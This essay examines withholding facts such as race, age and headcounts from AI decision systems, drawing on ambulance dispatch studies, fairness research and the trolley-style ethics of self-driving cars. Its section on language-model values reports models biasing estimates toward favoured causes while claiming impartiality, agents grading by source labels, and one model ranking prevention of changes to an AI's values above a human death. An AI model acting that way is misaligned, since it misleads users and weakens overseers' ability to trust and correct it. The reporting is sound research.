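# Withholding morally sensitive information from AI systems as a safety measure

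## What it means to blind a system to a fact

Designers of AI systems that make decisions about people sometimes withhold certain facts from them so that the systems cannot treat one person better or worse than another because of those facts. For example, an emergency service with more callers than ambulances might use software to decide who gets the next ambulance. The designers give the software each patient's symptoms and the answers to the call-taker's questions, but leave out age, race and name. Blinding a decision-making system to a fact means arranging for it to have no access to that fact. The system without access is called the blinded system, and the same system with access is called the unblinded system. Telling a system to disregard a fact it still has is not blinding, though people often confuse the two.

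The case is invented, but software of roughly this kind exists. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, ran a randomized trial at two Swedish dispatch centres, in situations where at least two low-priority patients were waiting for an ambulance. A model scored each patient's risk, and in a random half of the situations the dispatcher could see which patient scored highest. The first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time when dispatchers could see this and 62.5% of the time when they could not, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. The model's 2,367 inputs include age, gender and location, so it is not blind to age. Most of the inputs stand for words in the dispatchers' notes or answers to set questions. The team's description of the inputs does not mention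 race or the patient's name.

According to *Survey* (Carey, 2026), 42% of 911 centres in the United States are using, piloting or evaluating AI, though the 740 professionals who answered thought it should start with routine work such as transcribing calls. EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) describes a 2019 memo warning that AI could introduce bias by accent, disability and race. Seattle's fire department had not addressed the memo when it began using AI on live medical calls in 2023.

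### Morally loaded information

A fact is morally loaded when people disagree about whether using it in a decision about people is morally acceptable. Few would object if a dispatcher sent the ambulance to the patient with the weaker pulse, but more would object if the dispatcher chose by race or fame. Most of the facts that designers consider withholding are headcounts, demographic traits or identities, and the dispute is different for each.

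A headcount is the number of people a choice affects. Planners routinely use headcounts to decide where to station ambulances. According to *Fairness over time in dynamic resource allocation with an application in Healthcare* (2021), they usually aim to place ambulances where they can quickly reach as many people as possible. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) reports that models with this objective favour densely populated areas, so rural patients wait longer. On one view this is right, because every extra person within reach is another reason to put the ambulance there. On another, someone on a remote farm has as good a claim to an ambulance as someone in a tower block, and should not lose every time for having few neighbours.

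Demographic traits, such as age, sex, race, religion and disability, place a person in a group. They are difficult to handle because they are often predictive. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) discusses an algorithm that Austrian officials used to allocate job training to unemployed people, which took gender as an input. When critics complained of discrimination, the officials answered that the predictions reflected people's actual chances in the labour market. But those chances may themselves be partly the result of discrimination, in which case a lower score for women passes that discrimination on. Age raises a further problem in the ambulance case. Someone could accept its use as evidence that an older patient may be more likely to deteriorate, but find it appalling as a reason to care less about a patient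 who has fewer years left to save.

An identity is the fact of who a particular person is, such as a named individual, the mayor, the dispatcher's brother, or the system's own user. Favouring someone because of who they are usually looks like corruption, but not always. A doctor owes things to her own patients that she does not owe to strangers, and a person might reasonably expect an assistant to take their side in some matters. If a user describes a quarrel to a chatbot and asks who is right, the model may flatter the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters replaced the labels "My side" and "Their side" with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", so that no label showed the model which party was the user.

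### Objectives, predictions and proxies

How a system uses a fact depends on its objective, which is the quantity its makers build or train it to maximize or minimize. The Swedish team trained their model to predict four outcomes: abnormal findings when the crew first examines the patient, transport to hospital with lights and sirens, treatment by the crew, and admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days. They combined the four predicted likelihoods into one risk score, weighted 4:2:1:1. Age has no term of its own in the score and affects it only to the extent that it helps predict those outcomes.

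The Swedish model makes a prediction, and a human dispatcher decides where the ambulance goes after talking to the nurses who took the calls. Other systems choose the action themselves. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender that selects posts to get as many clicks from a user as possible. The posts can change the user's opinions, which can lead to more clicks, so the system's choices alter the quantity it is scored on. The paper's other example is a model that predicts a student's university grade. That model is scored on accuracy, and in the paper's set-up its prediction does not affect the grade.

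Predicting and choosing are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Spangler and colleagues found that dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the score, and in 54.0% when they could not. A prediction can therefore strongly influence the decision. Even so, anyone who proposes blinding has to specify which part of the decision process should lack the fact. Removing age from the Swedish model would not hide it from the nurses, who have just been on the phone with the patient.

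Withholding a fact might not fully remove it from the model either. The Swedish system takes call type as an input, and one of the call types is "general elderly". An input like this, which is statistically linked to a withheld fact, is a proxy for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of names on a résumé, which reveal gender, and adds that a combination of inputs, such as a person's browsing history, can do the same even when no single input does. Proxy leakage occurs when a withheld fact regains its influence through its proxies.

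### Four ways of not using a fact

A company that says its software "does not use" race may mean any of at least four things:

- The fact is absent from the input. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* gives the example of a hiring algorithm whose developers have removed gender, race and age from the data it receives about each applicant.
- The fact is absent from the training data, or the developers have erased it inside the model. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, cite work by Richard Zemel and others, who tried to train an internal summary of each person's data that is statistically independent of the protected trait.
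- The fact is present, but an instruction or a law forbids its use. An employer who interviews applicants can usually see their sex, and Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids choosing among them on that basis.
- The fact is absent from the objective. The Swedish model takes in the patient's age but ranks patients on four medical outcomes.

A system is blinded to a fact if the fact is kept out of its input or successfully erased inside the model. Leaving the fact out of the training data counts as blinding only if the fact does not reach the system by another route during use. Forbidding the system to use a fact is not blinding, because the fact is still there and the restriction works only if the system complies. Language models often comply poorly. In the self-blinding experiments, they sometimes sided with the user even when their instructions told them not to. Leaving a fact out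 of the objective is not blinding either, since the fact may still help the system achieve something that the objective does contain.

Developers can also use a fact in training and withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, examine a family of methods that do this with protected traits. Some add a penalty to the training objective when the model's predictions correlate with the trait. The resulting model is blind to an applicant's sex, for example, even though its developers used sex to train it. Whether such a model "uses" sex depends on which of the four meanings is intended. Lipton and colleagues also warn against assuming that a system blind in the technical sense is blind in the legal sense. US law on intentional discrimination covers the deliberate use of a proxy (their example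 is literacy tests for voters), so an employer can delete a field from the data and still break the law.

Of the four meanings, absence from the input and absence from the objective are the easiest to confuse in a designed system, though either can occur without the other. Designers also have the best information about these two. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) points out that people who train a machine-learning system know both its objective and the information it can access, which they seldom know about a human decision-maker. In the table, an objective counts a fact if the fact enters directly into the quantity the system is meant to maximize or minimize.

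| | The objective counts the fact | The objective does not count the fact |
|---|---|---|
| The system can observe the fact | Headcounts in ambulance siting: the software has the population figures, and a plan scores better the more people it reaches | Age in the Swedish model of Spangler and colleagues: an input, but with no term in the risk score |
| The system cannot observe the fact | Sex in a hiring model of the kind that Lipton and colleagues examine: training penalizes correlation with sex, and the finished model runs without it | Race in the invented ambulance system, if its score covers only medical outcomes |

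Everitt and colleagues supply a formal version of this grid. They draw a decision problem as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. An arrow from a fact into the decision means that the system observes it, and an arrow from a fact into the objective means that the objective depends on it directly. The diagram also shows something that the grid leaves out, namely whether an observed fact makes any difference. Write V* for the highest expected score that any decision rule can reach. An observed fact is material if cutting the system's access to it lowers that ceiling:

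V*(without the fact) < V*(with the fact)

In their grade-prediction example, the model receives each applicant's gender and high school, and its objective is accuracy. The example assumes that gender has no effect on grades, that race affects which high school a student attends, and that the school affects the grade. Gender is observed but immaterial, so the most accurate predictor can ignore it. Race is neither observed nor material, which puts it in the bottom right cell of the table. The most accurate predictor still responds to race, because changing an applicant's race would change the school and so the prediction. If the designers also withhold the high school, the predictor stops responding to race. Race then becomes material, and if a later input revealed it, the most accurate predictor would start to use it. A fact's cell in the table therefore does not determine how much the fact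 influences the output.

### Fairness through unawareness

The most common form of blinding is to drop a protected trait (one that discrimination law covers, such as sex or race) from a model's inputs. Machine-learning researchers call this fairness through unawareness. Under the definition in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026), an algorithm is fair as long as protected attributes "are not explicitly used in decision making". Fairness in this sense depends on what goes into the decision, regardless of the outcomes for each group.

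The idea entered the research literature as "fairness through blindness", which Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) included in a list of discriminatory practices in an appendix to *Fairness Through Awareness*. They described it as simply ignoring attributes such as sex or race. They proposed instead a public measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and a rule that similar people must receive similar treatment. The "awareness" in the title refers to that measure. Five years later Hardt and colleagues were using the phrase "fairness through unawareness" for an approach they again rejected, because other data can reveal the trait. That name has stuck. Höltgen and Oliver have since argued that researchers dismissed the approach too quickly.

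These definitions are loose, because "ignore" and "not explicitly used" fit both a model that never receives the applicant's sex and one that receives it but gives it no weight. Only the first model is blinded. The looseness also makes unawareness awkward to check from outside. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) observes that one can properly establish unawareness only by examining the program itself. When a system is opaque, the nearest substitute is a counterfactual swap, which means feeding it two cases that differ only in the protected trait and comparing the outputs.

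People with no training in the field arrive at much the same idea. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), twelve participants wrote criteria about which features a model should use and how, and nine of them specified features that developers should leave out of training. Their exclusions went beyond legally protected traits. One participant wanted to exclude gender, foreign-worker status and whether the applicant had a telephone.

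The idea of judging without certain facts is much older than AI. The blindfold on statues of Justice now stands for impartiality, but it began as mockery. The first known image, a 1494 woodcut discussed in *Special Section Volume 66:1* of the McGill Law Journal, shows a fool tying the blindfold on Justice. The philosopher John Rawls gave the idea its best-known modern form in the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people agree on principles of justice without knowing their own personal characteristics, social position or idea of a good life. They still know what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* calls "general facts" about psychology, economics and the other sciences. Rawls meant the veil for choosing the basic rules of a whole society, whereas the ambulance software ranks particular patients.

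## When knowing less can make a decision better

Anyone arguing for blinding has to address a theorem published in 1967 by the British statistician I. J. Good, who proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes expected utility. Utility measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is.

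### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can either choose an act now, or first learn the answer to some question at no cost and then choose. Write P(e) for the probability of each possible answer e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that answer. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act to cover every answer. An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each answer. The best that each can expect is:

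Choosing now: max_a Σ_e P(e) EU(a | e)

Learning first: Σ_e P(e) max_a EU(a | e)

For any given answer, the act chosen in the upper line does no better than the best act for that answer. This is therefore also true on average, so the lower line is at least as large as the upper one. The two are equal only if a single act is best, or tied for best, whatever the answer is.

For example, a dispatcher has one ambulance and two patients, X and Y. The ambulance would raise X's chance of survival by 0.30. It would raise Y's by 0.60 or 0.10, with equal probability, and a blood-sugar reading would show which. Without the reading, the dispatcher should send the ambulance to Y, for an expected gain of 0.35. With the reading, she can send it to Y when Y would gain 0.60 and to X otherwise, which raises the expected gain to 0.45.

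Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion clearly false as a general claim and examines the assumptions in its proof. The proof assumes that learning the answer takes no money, time or effort and does not affect the events that decide whether an act succeeds. It also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities and updates them by the standard rule. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who puts the chance of rain between 30% and 60% and cannot narrow that range.

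The theorem's most important assumption for blinding is that a single agent holds the beliefs, has the utility function and makes the choice. Designers who shared their system's objective and trusted its probabilities would have no reason to withhold a fact that was free to obtain. A case for withholding it therefore needs a reason the theorem does not cover. The four main candidates are that the system's objective differs from the designers', that fairness rules out certain grounds for a decision whatever the outcome, that people would game or distrust a system that knew the fact, and that machines should not make some tradeoffs at all.

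### A system with a different objective

People sometimes have reason to keep information from themselves. In *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, Carrillo and Mariotti (2000) model someone deciding whether to consume a good that may harm them later. The person can freely learn how harmful it is, but their preferences are inconsistent over time, and they cannot bind their future selves. A smoker who overestimates the danger might abstain out of fear. If she learned that the risk was lower, she might start smoking again tomorrow, which she does not want today. Carrillo and Mariotti show that such a person may rationally stop learning, and that every equilibrium with this kind of ignorance is better for her successive selves than learning everything.

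This does not contradict Good, because the self who acts on the information has different preferences from the self who decides whether to get it. Designers who delegate decisions to a machine may be in the same position. Their argument for blinding has three premises:

- The system gives some people's interests more weight than its designers would.
- It can apply the extra weight only if it can tell who those people are.
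- The extra weight does more damage than the prediction errors that the system will make without the fact.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, as a small example shows. A system must send its one ambulance to a patient from group A or a patient from group B, and it counts the survival of group A patients 1.1 times as much as it should. In case one, the ambulance would raise A's chance of survival by 0.58 and B's by 0.60. Group membership predicts nothing here, so a system blinded to it estimates these gains just as well. In case two, the true gains are 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B, but group membership is medically informative, and without it the blinded system estimates B's gain at only 0.45. The table shows how each system scores A and B, and what it loses by its choice.

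| | Case one (true gains: A 0.58, B 0.60) | Case two (true gains: A 0.50, B 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded | A 0.58, B 0.60: picks B, loses nothing | A 0.50, B 0.45: picks A, loses 0.10 |
| Unblinded, factor of 1.1 | A 0.638, B 0.60: picks A, loses 0.02 | A 0.55, B 0.60: picks B, loses nothing |
| Unblinded, factor of 1.5 | A 0.87, B 0.60: picks A, loses 0.02 | A 0.75, B 0.60: picks A, loses 0.10 |

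With a bias factor of 1.1, blinding improves the outcome by 0.02 in case one and worsens it by 0.10 in case two. If case one makes up a share p of all decisions, blinding helps overall only when 0.02p > 0.10(1 − p), which means case one has to be more than five times as common as case two. With a factor of 1.5, the unblinded system is wrong in both cases, so blinding never does worse, and it does better whenever case one comes up. The unblinded system starts to get case two wrong at a factor of 1.2. Below about 1.03, the bias is too small to change either decision, and blinding only does harm.

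Good's theorem still holds for the system's own objective. In case one, the unblinded system's choice scores 0.638 on that objective, while the blinded system's choice of B scores 0.60. However, the unblinded system does worse on lives saved.

Blinding can make a decision worse even when the bias is large. Suppose in another case that the true gains are 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, but the system estimates A's gain at 0.45 when it doesn't know the group. The unblinded system correctly picks A, however much it favours group A. The blinded system picks B and loses 0.10. So designers need to know both how strong the favouritism is and how often knowing the group would correct an estimate in the favoured group's direction.

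The main objection to this argument is that designers who know about a wrong weight should correct it. If they knew the factor was 1.1, they could divide it out, and the system would get all these cases right with full information. Blinding makes more sense when they suspect a bias they cannot measure or remove. But then they may also be unable to tell whether the factor is closer to 1.1 or 1.5. Sometimes they can compare the blinded and unblinded versions on past cases with known outcomes, without knowing the factor. How much accuracy real systems lose when designers withhold a fact is a separate empirical question.

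### Grounds that a fair procedure excludes

Some people favour blinding without expecting it to improve outcomes. They think nobody should lose out because of certain facts about them, such as their race, even when using those facts would save more lives. If a system cannot base a decision on a fact it has no access to, blinding is a way to respect that principle.

Good's theorem does not refute this argument, because it compares ways of deciding only by their expected outcomes. Giving unfair decisions a low utility might bring fairness under the theorem, but the system would then trade fairness against lives at some rate, and the people who make this argument reject any such trade.

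Case two is harder for defenders of blinding. B had more to gain than A, but the blinded system passed her over because it lacked a medically relevant fact about her. She could reasonably complain that this was unfair too. Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people must receive similar treatment supports her complaint, since without the fact the system cannot tell that her need is different from A's. A defender of blinding could answer that B was the victim of an honest mistake, which is less of an insult than losing out because of her group. But in case two the mistake causes, on average, one death in every ten such decisions. Someone who thinks avoiding the insult does not justify those deaths will reject this answer, and no further fact about the system is likely to change their mind.

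The argument also depends on whether blinding works. If the system can infer the withheld fact from proxies, it can still base its decision on it.

### Gaming and distrust

Good's proof assumes that getting the information changes nothing else. This assumption often fails when the information is about people, because they may behave differently if they know what the system takes into account. If dispatch software gave older patients lower priority, a caller might say her father is 70 when he is 85. If callers believed the software could see their immigration status, some might not call at all. The argument for blinding is that people will lie or avoid calling, and that this will do more harm than the information could do good.

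Economic work on delegation supports the general idea. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) considers a principal, such as an employer, who relies on threats to make an agent work hard. Suppose she threatens to dismiss a worker if his results are poor. She has no reason to spare him if she knows little about why they were poor, but if she can easily find out that he is talented and was unlucky, she will want to keep him. If he expects this, he has less reason to work hard. Crémer shows that easier access to information about the agent's performance can weaken incentives because it makes the principal's commitment not to renegotiate less believable. In *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, Crémer (2009) finds that reducing the flow of information between the two can also give the agent stronger incentives to reveal what he privately knows.

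An emergency service faces a similar problem of commitment. It might sincerely promise that its software will ignore immigration status, but as long as it holds the data, callers have to trust it to keep that promise under political pressure. The service has much less to promise if it never collects the data.

Blinding helps only with the information that the service withholds from the software. Callers can still exaggerate chest pain, because the software needs to know their symptoms. The reassurance also depends on people believing that the system is blind, which outsiders usually cannot check. The people whom blinding is meant to reassure may be the hardest to convince, because callers who distrust the service may also doubt its claim that the system is blind.

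### Choices that a machine should not make

A person might also think that no machine should decide whose life matters more, however good its judgement is. A human dispatcher can explain such a choice to the relatives and answer for it in court, but a machine cannot. On this view, a system that has patients' ages will end up weighing patients' lives against each other, so its designers should withhold the ages. Some people make the same argument against letting a machine count the lives at stake.

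The usual reply is that the system must still decide where to send ambulances. Without the patients' ages, it will still send help to old and young people in some proportion, and its designers have accepted that proportion, whatever it is, by withholding the ages. Withholding age also leaves the choice to a human only if someone involved knows the patients' ages and has enough time to use them. The Swedish dispatchers in the trial by Spangler and colleagues met this condition because they could talk to the nurses and depart from the model's ranking. If the software sent out ambulances by itself, withholding age from it would mean that nobody considered age.

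### Do language models have weights that nobody chose?

The argument from a different objective depends more than the others on how much a system favours some people over others. In the ambulance example, this factor was given. In conventional software, somebody usually has to write such a factor into the code or the objective, but a language model could pick one up in training without anyone intending it.

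Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find out whether they do. They wrote short descriptions of 500 possible outcomes and gave them in pairs to 23 language models, asking which state of the world the model would prefer and allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has a utility that varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model picks x over y is then:

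P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability. This formula fitted the choices of larger language models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle, where the model picks x over y, y over z and z over x.

To compare lives in different countries, the team varied the number of people whom each outcome saved. For each country X they fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people there:

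U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

If two countries' curves have the same slope a, then saving N people in X is worth as much as saving M people in Y when M/N = exp((b_X − b_Y)/a). This ratio is the exchange rate between them. Mazeika and colleagues found an exchange rate of about ten American lives to one Japanese life in GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models. The model ranked lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They add that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

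The formula gives some reason for caution about the size of these ratios. A ratio of ten means that changing the nationality affects the model's choices as much as multiplying the number of people by ten. The model may strongly favour one nationality, or it may respond only weakly to numbers. If it hardly distinguishes between 100 lives and 1,000, even a slight preference between nationalities will produce a large ratio.

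Critics have mostly objected to the wording of the question. A model asked which state of the world it prefers might choose the more welcome piece of news rather than decide whom to save. When one critic reran the experiment with each option also stating who would die, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. The research team has said that the exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. An informal rerun on newer models in 2025 found large gaps between races in several of them, but it also showed that wording affects the results. One model ranked "undocumented immigrants" at the top of its list of immigration categories and "illegal aliens" near the bottom, although both terms refer to the same people.

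Replications in 2026 found that the rankings were more stable than the exchange rates. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and the rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89. Rankings within human life were among the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did not do so for any region when it had no context or was writing a news article or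 a Reddit post.

Trhlik and colleagues calculated ratios of fitted utilities, not of numbers of lives, so their rates cannot be used as the factor in the ambulance example. But if that factor varied as much as these rates do, a system measured at 1.1 in one setting could be well above 1.5 in another. Designers would have to measure the factor in the setting where they planned to use the system.

The models' choices also may not reflect consistent values at all. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) note that a utility function is fairly easy to fit to a fixed set of choices. For a harder test, they wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to pick an outcome as the outcome improves. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of comparisons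 without reasoning and in 58.6% with it, and a smaller model from the same family did better. The test is strict, because a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure. But the results do not support the claim that larger models are more coherent.

Even a consistent preference may not affect what a model does outside the questionnaire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the original procedure on seven models, with lives saved by nationality and religion among the outcomes. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the entry written for the model's favoured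 outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could detect better work.

These results are less reassuring for triage than for essay writing. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers, but a dispatch system can treat people unequally just by choosing between them, and the preferences show up in choices between outcomes. More ordinary questions about people can also bring out regional differences. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) asked five models how much people in different countries should receive for their time. In Asia and South America, all five set the figure below what national income would predict more often than above it. In Oceania, they set it above the prediction for 64.5% of countries on average. The paper does not treat national income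 as the correct standard, so these differences are not necessarily errors.

Other experiments have found that models' values do affect their work, often without the user being able to tell. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause otherwise, or the reverse. Most models shifted their estimates in the direction that favoured the good cause. Claude models often adjusted the number repeatedly until it was on the right side of the threshold, while stating in their reasoning that they were being impartial. In an exploratory test, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Many of the biases were small, but a system's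 own account of its reasoning is not enough to rule them out.

One of these experiments comes close to directly comparing blinding a system with instructing it. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade a file of answers that all came from the same language model but were labelled as coming from different ones. Every agent gave higher grades to answers labelled as coming from a more capable model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also favoured answers labelled as coming from an Anthropic model over those labelled as coming from an OpenAI model. Codex, OpenAI's agent, did the reverse on one of the two sets of answers. When the experimenters told the agents to grade fairly, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. Deleting the labels would have prevented the bias in both, since without them the agents could not have told the answers apart by source.

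## Headcounts: should a machine be able to count the people at risk?

People who want to hide a patient's race from dispatch software mostly agree that race should not decide who gets help, but there is no such agreement about the number of people at risk. Many people think it obvious that a driver who must hit either five people or one should hit the one. Some philosophers deny that the numbers give any reason to do so, and some lawyers think that no state may write such a rule into a machine. Self-driving cars make this a practical question, because someone has to decide in advance what the software will do.

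Suppose a self-driving car's brakes fail. It can take either of two paths, with five people on one and one person on the other, and anyone on the path it takes will die. A car that can count will steer towards the one person. A car blinded to the headcount can detect only that there are people on both paths, which gives it no reason to favour either, so it might as well flip a coin. A third option is a weighted lottery, in which each group's chance of being spared is proportional to its size.

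| | Each of the five survives | The one survives | Expected deaths | Someone equally likely to be any of the six survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Weighted lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.67 | 13/18 (0.72) |
| Counting | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 (0.83) |

The last column describes a person who knows that she will be one of the six but not which one. Counting gives her a 5/6 chance of survival, because she survives if she is among the five. Under the coin flip, her chance is the same wherever she is. For the person actually standing alone, counting is the worst of the three procedures, because it gives him no chance of survival.

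### Taurek's case against counting

The American philosopher John Taurek defended the coin flip in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his main example, someone has a dose of a life-saving drug. One person, David, needs all of it to survive, while five others need only a fifth each. Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David, and thinks David may take it without wronging the five. If David may put his own survival first, Taurek argues, then anyone else who owns the drug and has no special obligation to the five may give it to David. He concludes that there is no general duty to save the larger number.

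Taurek also denies that five deaths are worse than one, if "worse" means worse from no particular person's point of view. Each of the five stands to lose one life, as does David, and nobody stands to lose five. In his view, someone who cares equally about all six people should give each of them the same chance, which a coin flip does.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David's permission to keep the drug shows little about what a third party should do, because people may favour themselves in ways that others may not favour them. A person might be allowed to save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, but a bystander who could save either should save the life. The reply fits the car well, since a car has no life of its own to put first. Parfit also thought that Taurek misunderstood equal concern: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

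In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Frances Kamm set out an argument that does not depend on adding up losses. In her example, a rescuer can save either one person, A, or two others, B and C.

- It is worse if B and C both die than if only B dies.
- B's death is exactly as bad as A's death.
- Putting A in B's place in the first step, it is worse if B and C die than if only A dies.

The argument is valid if "worse" has the same meaning throughout, but Taurek would object to that assumption. He could accept that the first step describes something worse for C, but he does not believe in the impartial kind of "worse" that would allow the substitution.

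T. M. Scanlon had a different reason to look for an argument of this kind. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that only the complaints of individuals, not the pooled complaints of a group, count as grounds for rejecting them. He argues that this does not commit him to Taurek's coin flip. If a rescuer would flip a coin between A and B, and still flips it after C has joined B, then C's presence has made no difference. C can complain, as an individual, that the rescuer has treated her life as if it were worth nothing, so her claim should break the tie. In the car's case, one of the five balances the one person on the other path, and the other four break the tie.

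Michael Otsuka objected in 2000 that this still relies on combining the claims of a group. C's claim decides the outcome only because B's claim already balances A's. Compared with A one at a time, neither B nor C has the stronger complaint. I think this objection is unresolved.

 Philosophers still disagree about it.

Scanlon's tie-breaker applies only when the harms on each side are comparable. In his best-known example, Jones, a technician at a television station, is receiving painful electric shocks, and the staff can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him however many viewers there are. Someone can therefore favour saving five lives over one without believing that enough small harms outweigh a large one.

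### Agreeing to a rule in advance

Taurek allowed one exception. A coast guard captain may have a duty to sail to the larger of two groups stranded on an island, because the islanders share the rescue boat and could all have accepted such a policy beforehand, when none of them knew who would end up in the smaller group.

The same reasoning is common in the debate about self-driving cars. *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice* (Bracanović, 2024) describes Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument that everyone should want all cars to minimize deaths because this lowers each person's risk of dying in traffic. They think the state must impose the setting, since passengers given the choice would often protect themselves.

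The table supports this argument for someone who is equally likely to be any of the six, but not everyone is. Let s be the probability that a particular person, if caught in a crash like this, is the one on her own. Her chance of surviving is 1 − s if the car counts and 1/2 if it flips a coin, so counting is better for her only when s is below 1/2. This is probably true of a child who walks to school with classmates, but it may not be true of someone who cycles home alone from a night shift. If it isn't, counting could raise the cyclist's risk to lower other people's.

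Bracanović objects that passengers and pedestrians benefit differently from self-driving cars. A car set to decide only by numbers would save three passengers over two pedestrians. He thinks this is unjust because the burdens of an institution should reflect the benefits people get from it. In his view, letting the car consider other features of the people involved would not help, because that would come too close to discrimination. He would prefer engineers to reduce deaths by technical means that do not require choosing whom to save.

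### The German commission

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen experts, among them lawyers, philosophers, engineers and a bishop, to draw up ethical rules for automated driving. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains twenty rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 deals with choices between people, and has four parts:

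- Distinctions based on personal features, such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, are strictly prohibited.
- Offsetting victims against one another is also prohibited.
- General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries "may be justifiable".
- People involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts are hard to reconcile, because a car that steers towards one person to spare five seems both to offset victims against one another and to reduce the number of injuries.

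The commission's explanation is that programmers write their rule before anyone knows who will be hurt. If the rule reduces the risk to every road user equally, it was also in the interests of the people it later harms. The commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand but is in everyone's interest when the policy begins. It therefore concludes that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be compatible with Germany's constitutional guarantee of human dignity.

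The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It considers every killing by an automated vehicle wrong and says that nobody has a duty to die for others. But it says a different answer may be right when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them to save. The commission admits that it had not finished discussing such cases or reached full consensus, and it recommends further study.

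The case of the car with failed brakes remains unsettled. If the car is skidding and will hit either one person or a group of five, all six are already in danger, and the commission leans towards saving the five. If it is heading straight for the five while the one stands safely on the pavement, swerving looks like the forbidden sacrifice. Yet a program written in advance to minimize deaths might swerve in both cases. People can approve a general policy for human drivers and still condemn a particular act, because a driver decides again at the moment of the crash, whereas the car only runs its program. Anyone who approves the program has therefore also approved any swerve it makes onto the pavement, unless the program contains an exception.

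### The hijacked aircraft

The prohibition on offsetting draws on German constitutional law. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to protect people on the ground. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent passengers for others, because this would treat the passengers as mere instruments. The Ethics Commission notes that lawyers and philosophers dispute this position, but says lawmakers should respect it.

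Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist who sat on the commission, told Just Auto that numbers had been "a topic of much debate" among its members. He said cars differ from the aircraft because the plane contains real people whom others can identify, while a car's programmers do not know who its victims will be.

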